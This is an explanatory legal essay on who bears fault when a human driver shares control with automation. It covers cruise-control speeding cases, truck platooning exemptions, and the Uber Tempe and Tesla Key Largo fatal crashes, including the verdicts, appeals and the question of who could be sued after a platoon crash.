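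In *State v. Baker* (1977), the Kansas Court of Appeals upheld the speeding conviction of a driver who said his cruise control had stuck. The judges accepted that a driver would have a valid defence if the speeding resulted from something unforeseen that the driver had not caused and could not prevent. But Baker had chosen to switch on a device over which he "had or should have had absolute control". The court also rejected his claim that, without actual physical control of the car, he wasn't its driver while the device was stuck. His evidence might have been a reason for a lighter penalty, but it was not a defence. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *8-1336* records that Kansas repealed the speed law in 1996, and its notes still list *Baker* as deciding that a defective cruise control is no defence.

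The Kansas judges compared Baker's case with others in which a part of the vehicle had failed:

| Case | What failed | Did the driver have a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| *State v. Kremer*, Minnesota, 1962 | Brakes, without warning | Yes |
| *Kettering v. Greene*, Ohio, 1966 | The brakes of a city bus | No, even though the driver was not responsible for maintaining them |
| *State v. Weller*, Connecticut, 1967 | The spring that closes the throttle | Yes |
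| *State v. Packin*, New Jersey, 1969 | Cruise control | No |
| *State v. Baker*, Kansas, 1977 | Cruise control | No |

Except in Ohio, the courts distinguish between a car's essential parts and a device the driver chose to use. The two cruise-control courts gave different reasons for this distinction. The New Jersey court relied on how easily Packin could have slowed down. The Kansas court could not rely on that as much, because Baker said he had tried to slow down, though it noted that he managed to stop when the police told him to. It relied mainly on his choice to delegate control of his speed to the device.

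Both decisions make sense for ordinary cruise control, because a speed limit is a poor safeguard if drivers can escape it by blaming a malfunction that only they saw. In a later decision that vLex excerpts under *People v. Caddy* (1975), a court remarked that drivers caught speeding often blame their cruise control.

Courts can therefore divide the driving between two people, but the courts in *Packin* and *Baker* did not divide it between a person and a machine. The human remains the driver of the whole vehicle, including the functions the machine performs.

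### Being the driver and being at fault

Steering is enough to make someone a driver, at least in the American cases, but a driver may not have been able to prevent the harm. The English Court of Appeal's decision in *R v OFM* (2026) makes this distinction especially clear. A man leaned into a parked car and turned the ignition key to warm it up. The car was in gear and the handbrake was not fully on, so it shot forward and killed a baby. He said he couldn't reach either brake, and an expert confirmed that reaching them would have been difficult.

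The trial judge ruled that the defendant could not have been driving because he had no real control over where the car went. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that starting the engine is normally part of driving and that a person need not have effective control to be the driver. Otherwise, careless motorists would stop being drivers as soon as they lost control of their cars. The court allowed the prosecution's appeal and left it to a jury to decide whether he was driving, according to Geoffrey Miller Solicitors' *When Does "Driving" Begin* (2026).

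That reasoning is hard to fault, but it means that finding someone to be the driver doesn't show that they could have stopped the car. Oldridge mentions a man who fell asleep in a car while his brother-in-law was driving. He woke to find it rolling downhill with nobody in the driver's seat, and steered it for 200 yards until he could safely stop. A court held that he was the driver, though he may well have prevented a crash.

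Serious driving offences usually need more than driver status. In Britain, a person drives dangerously if their driving falls far below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and if such a driver would find the danger obvious. Driving a vehicle whose condition is obviously dangerous also counts. Ormerod and Laird explain in *Selected road traffic offences* that a hidden defect is not enough, because a careful driver would not notice it. British law also counts a separate steersman as a driver, but Parliament made an exception for the offence of causing death by dangerous driving. Oldridge thought the steersman rule mattered only for vintage traction engines and steam wagons.

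Civil negligence claims separate the questions further, because an injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the injury. Anyone driving on a public road owes other road users this duty, but the claimant must still prove that the driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury.

A 1971 decision about a driving lesson shows how a court can divide fault when two people share the controls. The learner, Mrs Weston, panicked on a bend and failed to straighten the wheel. Her instructor, Mr Nettleship, grabbed the handbrake and tried to straighten the wheel himself, but too late. The car hit a lamp post and he broke his knee, according to E-lawresources' *Nettleship v Weston*. He sued her, and she argued that a learner should not be held to the standard of a qualified driver. The court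 held her to that standard, but also found the instructor jointly responsible and halved his damages, according to LawTeacher's *Nettleship v Weston*.

The ordinary standard is hard for a learner to meet but may be quite easy for an experienced truck driver. A platoon driver can't use inexperience with the system as a defence. But a driver who takes a second and a half to brake isn't careless if a competent driver would need that long.

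### A following truck that brakes late

In the earlier example of a lost radio message, the following truck brakes late even though the person in it is steering and watching the road. That person is almost certainly legally the driver. If they had been drinking or had lost their licence, the state could prosecute them for that, regardless of the late braking.

Whether the driver is to blame for the collision depends first on the charge. There is no general offence of braking late, so the obvious charge is following too closely, and here *Packin* and *Baker* could matter a great deal. A fixed minimum distance, such as Florida's 300 feet for trucks, works much like a speed limit, and the offence would be complete before anyone braked. A driver who lets a machine hold the truck at 50 feet has delegated the task of keeping the legal distance, and could expect a court to treat them as New Jersey's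 judges treated Packin. Where the law requires only a "reasonable and prudent" distance, the driver could at least argue that 50 feet was reasonable for a truck with radio-linked brakes.

Most states that want platoons have removed this ground of fault by exempting the following truck from the distance rule. The exemption also helps the driver in a civil claim, because American courts commonly treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself or as evidence of it. Under the exemption, the injured person has to prove that the gap was unreasonable or find some other carelessness. Despite the exemption, a court could still decide that 50 feet was too short for the weather or the load. Florida's exemption covered only testing, so it doesn't protect commercial drivers there.

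Some exemptions may also be weakest when a driver most needs them. Alabama's, for example, applies to trucks "engaged in electronic brake coordination". If the radio link failed, a prosecutor could argue that the trucks were no longer coordinating their brakes and that the ordinary distance rule applied again. On that reading, the driver would be breaking the law as soon as the link failed, without having done anything. A sensible court would allow time to drop back, but Alabama's wording doesn't guarantee it.

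The distinction between essential parts and optional devices is hard to apply when a charge depends on whether the driver could have avoided the harm. If the truck's air brakes fail, the driver is in the same position as the Minnesota motorist. If the brakes work but the software never applies them, a prosecutor will compare the system to cruise control, which the driver chose to switch on. The driver's lawyer can answer that at 50 feet the automated braking is as essential as the brakes, and that "touch the brake" is no use to someone who has about half a second. The driver has a good argument under New Jersey's reasoning, because the judges there cared whether Packin could have corrected the fault, but is worse off under the Kansas reasoning, because switching on the system was a choice.

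The truck driver may not have chosen to platoon, though, since a fleet can require it. But it didn't help Ohio's bus driver that someone else maintained his brakes, so an employee shouldn't count on arguing that the fleet made the choice.

### How causation divides the blame

Careless drivers sometimes escape part of the blame because careful driving would not have prevented the crash. In the earlier calculation for two trucks 19 metres apart, a driver who never brakes hits the trailer at 34 miles an hour, and one who brakes fully after 1.5 seconds still hits it at 20.

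A following driver who was reading a phone and never braked was plainly careless. But an attentive driver with the same reaction time would also have hit the trailer, so failing to brake didn't cause the collision, only raised the impact speed from 20 to 34 miles an hour. That increase could be the difference between a sore neck and a death, and a court would need expert evidence to say how much of the injury came from it. If the gap had been long enough for an attentive driver with that reaction time to stop, the same inattention would have caused the whole crash.

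An earlier mistake, such as setting out with soft brakes, could still make the driver liable for the whole collision. The driver's employer would normally have to pay for that negligence, so it also has a reason to care about such mistakes.

### Questions no platoon case has settled

None of these cases involved a platoon, but the reasoning in *Flager* might extend to one. Vickie was an operator because she controlled the brake and had agreed to share control. In a platoon, the lead driver's brake pedal also brakes the truck behind, so on a literal reading, the lead driver might be an operator of both trucks.

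The comparison isn't exact, because Patricia couldn't reach the scooter's brake, whereas the following driver has their own pedal, and sending a radio signal may not count as "actual physical control". But if a court accepted the comparison and also found a joint enterprise, the following driver's carelessness could count against an injured lead driver who sued. In Vickie's case, that would have defeated the claim. Most American states have since replaced that all-or-nothing rule with one that reduces the damages, so the lead driver might still recover something. The Michigan test also requires the two drivers to be each other's agents, which employees of separate fleets are unlikely to be.

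The developer's position is just as unclear. Florida law defines a "person" to include a corporation, and a driver as any person in actual physical control of a vehicle. Together, these definitions don't rule out treating the company whose software works the brakes as a driver, which is one of the answers Smith thought possible. For small delivery robots on pavements, the Florida Statutes explicitly define the operator as the "entity or its agent" that controls or monitors the machine. A lawyer suing a platoon developer as the driver would have to explain why the legislature wrote such a provision for delivery robots but not for trucks.

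## Who was held responsible after crashes with split control

In two fatal American crashes, a person and an automated system shared the driving. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car drove itself but relied on its human operator for emergency braking. The state prosecuted the operator but not Uber. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla steered while its driver pressed the accelerator. A jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver but also awarded $243 million against Tesla, which is appealing.

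### Uber's human brake

The car in Tempe was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The system steered, controlled the speed and stopped at traffic lights on a mapped 11.2-mile loop. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She had completed three weeks of training and travelled the loop 73 times with the system on.

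On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph speed limit, nearly 400 feet from the nearest crosswalk. This account comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
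| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up at about this time |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 s | Disengaged | Turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

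Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both companies thought the two sets of radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

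When Uber's system detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 miles an hour. At the braking rate that Tempe police estimated for that car on that road, it needed about 21 metres to stop. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so if the system had braked immediately, the car would probably still have hit her, but slowly. A person who learned of the danger at that moment would still have been reacting when the car reached Herzberg. Uber had therefore relied on a human for late braking that only a machine could have done soon enough to slow the car before impact.

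The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. If Vasquez had noticed Herzberg three seconds before impact and braked fully 1.5 seconds later, the car would have stopped before reaching her. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see considerably further than the car's video suggests.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the route, but its records contain no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It had also cut the crew from two operators to one.

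The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's oversight of testing. The board doesn't decide legal fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in civil claims for damages.

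Prosecutors in Yavapai County reviewed the case because their counterparts in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber. In a letter of 4 March, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Fortune (2019) reports that the County Attorney also recommended that police investigate Vasquez further, and that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

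Vasquez was later charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on three years of supervised probation and required her to compensate the victims for their economic losses. The civil claim was settled and the prosecution ended in a plea, so no jury compared her conduct with Uber's.

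### A Tesla on Card Sound Road

A jury did make that comparison after the Key Largo crash. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S he had owned for about three months, with Autopilot on. Autopilot, a Level 2 system, combined automatic steering with adaptive cruise control. The cruise control was limited to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62. Autopilot kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator also disabled the car's separate emergency braking.

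McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual alert. The car hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

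McGee accepted that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 miles an hour. He testified that he knew the car wasn't self-driving and that noticing stop signs was his job. But he also thought, wrongly, that Autopilot would stop for a parked car, and he had come to rely on that.

Tesla had plenty of notice that the driver wasn't paying attention. He had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months, and often got round them by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Tesla told owners in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, yet he was able to use it on a two-lane county road.

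### The verdict and the appeal

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They sued McGee separately and settled with him, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla argued before the trial that McGee alone was to blame. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She dismissed claims about manufacturing and misrepresentation but let the jury consider Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings.

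According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the plaintiffs' main criticisms of the design were that Tesla had not confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and had not done enough to keep drivers attentive.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's own losses at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owes only its share of those sums, which Claims Journal (2026) gives as $19.5 million and $23.1 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, and Tesla would have to pay all of that.

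In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee had overridden the car's safety features with his foot, and that no car in 2019 would have stopped for him. It said its tests of that year's most advanced cars supported this. That answers the complaint that the car failed to brake, but it is a weaker answer to the complaints about roads and attention, because a restriction on either might have kept McGee from using Autopilot there at all. But he could still have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as the plaintiffs' own experts conceded.

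Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. Business and insurance groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*.

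The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open on 9 November, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The sums below are based on the jury's award and the reductions that Tesla and the states have requested.

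| If the courts | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold the judgment | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Make all the reductions Tesla sought after the trial | $23m | $23m | $46m |
| Remove only the punitive damages | $42.6m | None | $42.6m |
| Find for Tesla | None | None | None |

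The appeals court could also order a new trial. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages measure how much each party contributed to the crash, and a company that contributed a third can still have acted recklessly. Tesla's better argument is that a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages earlier in 2025, in another crash case against the company, on evidence that Tesla calls materially identical.

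### Did the human absorb the blame?

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes how the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The legal outcome in Tempe fits that description, since only Vasquez was prosecuted and convicted. Her degree of control fits it less well, because she had a working brake and enough time to use it, and would have known to brake if she had been looking at the road. The NTSB called long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and found that Uber had not adequately recognised or guarded against it. Vasquez was to blame for her lapse, but her employer had made it more likely.

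In Key Largo the jury again assigned the driver the larger share of the fault, with good reason. But the crumple-zone account fails there because the jury also made Tesla pay for a third of the harm and awarded punitive damages for the company's own conduct. According to Tesla, Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. If the award survives, a civil jury will have condemned a manufacturer on grounds close to those of criminal law, whereas Arizona's prosecutors declined to charge Uber.

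Much of the difference between the two cases comes from the kind of proceeding, so they do not show that American law moved from blaming people to blaming companies. A prosecutor chooses whom to charge and a criminal court decides whether that defendant is guilty, while a civil jury can divide fault by percentages. Herzberg's family also had a civil claim, and a jury might have divided the fault in much the same way if Uber had not settled.

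Uber had trained Vasquez and paid her to watch for failures in an unfinished system, whereas McGee was a Tesla customer. The plaintiffs could also point to what Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had told the public about Autopilot.

Who the victim was may also have mattered. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo had done nothing wrong. A motorist injured by a platoon would be in their position, while a careless platoon driver suing over their own injuries would be more like the driver in the earlier trial.

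Juries may also be less willing to blame a manufacturer when the driver has taken over more completely. A reader's comment on Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) discusses a newer Tesla crash, in which the driver reportedly pressed the accelerator to the floor and reached 73 miles an hour on a residential street. The commenter argues that this driver can't shift the main blame to the car if the reported data are right.

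### Who could be sued after a platoon crash

No crash, lawsuit or regulator's decision from 2025 or 2026 seems to have involved a platoon, or a vehicle in which only the speed was automated. *Benavides* involved nearly the reverse, because the car steered while the driver, McGee, pressed the accelerator. Tesla's main defence was that McGee had overridden the automation by doing so. A platoon driver who only steers overrides nothing, so the supplier of a system that braked late could not use that defence.

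Congress has not passed a liability law for self-driving vehicles, and the federal safety regulator leaves fault to the courts and the states, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Claims after truck crashes used to name the driver and the trucking company. CCJ's *Who will be liable in driverless truck crashes?* (2026) predicts that these claims will involve many more defendants as software takes over more of the driving.

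In the earlier example of a lost radio message, the rear truck brakes a second late and hits the truck in front. If the collision also injures a passing motorist, the motorist could consider suing four parties.

| Defendant | What the motorist could allege | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The following driver | They ignored a warning or a visible hazard | An attentive driver may have had no time to prevent the crash |
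| The haulier that employs the driver | The driver was careless, or the company ordered platooning in unsuitable conditions | If the driver did nothing wrong, only the company's own mistakes count |
| The system supplier | The design was unsafe or the warnings were inadequate | The motorist needs software records and experts |
| The lead truck's operator | The lead driver braked for no reason, or the company neglected a faulty radio | Braking hard for a real hazard isn't careless |

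The driver is the easiest defendant to find, but on these facts the claim against the driver is probably the least likely to succeed. That also weakens the claim against the haulier. Reyes Law, a firm that represents injured people in Texas, says an employer's liability there depends closely on the driver's. It cites a 2025 decision in which the state's supreme court held that a truck driver had not legally caused the deaths in a crash on an icy road, and overturned the judgment. A motorist who couldn't show that the platoon driver caused the crash would have to prove that the haulier itself did something wrong, such as platooning trucks with badly matched brakes.

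The supplier therefore matters most. Tesla describes one of Florida's tests for a defective design, under which a product is defective if it did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended. A truck following at 50 feet with no adequate protection against a lost message would probably fail that test. In Texas the motorist would also have to prove that a safer design was available, and Reyes Law notes that courts there have not settled whether software is a product. The backup radar and braking on Britain's HelmUK trucks would be useful evidence of a safer design, as would a longer gap. A platoon supplier would find it harder than Tesla did to claim that nobody could have built a safer system.

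Several companies may have supplied the system. FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* notes that truck manufacturers currently build the hardware while software companies supply the driving system. Each could blame the other for a crash, and the company that ran the operations centre could blame both.

If damages are divided as in *Benavides*, where Tesla must pay only its own share, a victim who does not sue every party at fault could lose much of the compensation. For example, a jury might value the motorist's injuries at $10 million and put 60 per cent of the fault on the supplier, 25 per cent on the haulier and 15 per cent on the lead truck's operator. A motorist who sued only the haulier would then collect $2.5 million.

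The motorist would also need the trucks' data to show which company was at fault, and the potential defendants would hold most of it. Electrek reported that in October 2025 Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for deliberate violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A state that permits platoons could avoid a similar dispute by requiring operators to preserve radio and braking records after any collision.

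### Liability and care

Drivers can't notice a software fault that gives no sign, even under threat of liability. Liability can affect the outcome of such faults only through earlier choices, such as whether to drive in a platoon and how closely to follow.

The two crashes suggest that responsibility may not keep drivers attentive even to visible hazards. Vasquez's whole job was to be the responsible person, yet she spent a third of the drive looking down. McGee understood that he was responsible for the car, which recorded a strikeout when he didn't pay attention. That penalty was much quicker and more certain than a lawsuit, but he still received 23 of them. If responsibility did not keep these two people watching an open road, it is hard to see how it would prepare a platoon driver for a hidden braking fault.

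This evidence comes from two people who crashed, so it can't show how many others stayed alert because they feared being blamed. Uber's test cars had covered the Tempe loop about 50,000 times. To measure how liability affects drivers, researchers would need to compare people who do the same job under different liability rules, and record their attention before anything goes wrong.

Stricter limits might have restrained McGee more than the fear of a lawsuit did. Tesla later recalled its cars to strengthen Autopilot's controls against driver inattention. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, thought the new controls would probably have prevented the crash, because the car would have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day.

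Liability is more likely to change what companies do than what drivers do, because companies have more choices. Greenberg Traurig reports that the liability risk has led some carmakers to retreat from Level 3 systems, which drive the car but may need a person to take over. This doesn't show that roads became safer, since the people who would have used those systems still have to use something else.

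After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention as they drove, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and let its own system brake hard to reduce an impact. These changes addressed most of what had gone wrong, but they followed a death, a federal investigation, and the prospect of paying damages, so we can't tell how much liability contributed. Tesla's recall came after a federal investigation and before the *Benavides* verdict.

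In the appeal of the August 2025 verdict, Tesla argues that manufacturers will abandon safety features if juries punish them when drivers misuse their cars. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). If Tesla is right, carmakers should have begun to withdraw assistance features that reduce crashes since the verdict. If the lawyers are right, carmakers should have kept those features while tightening their checks on driver attention and limiting where the systems work.
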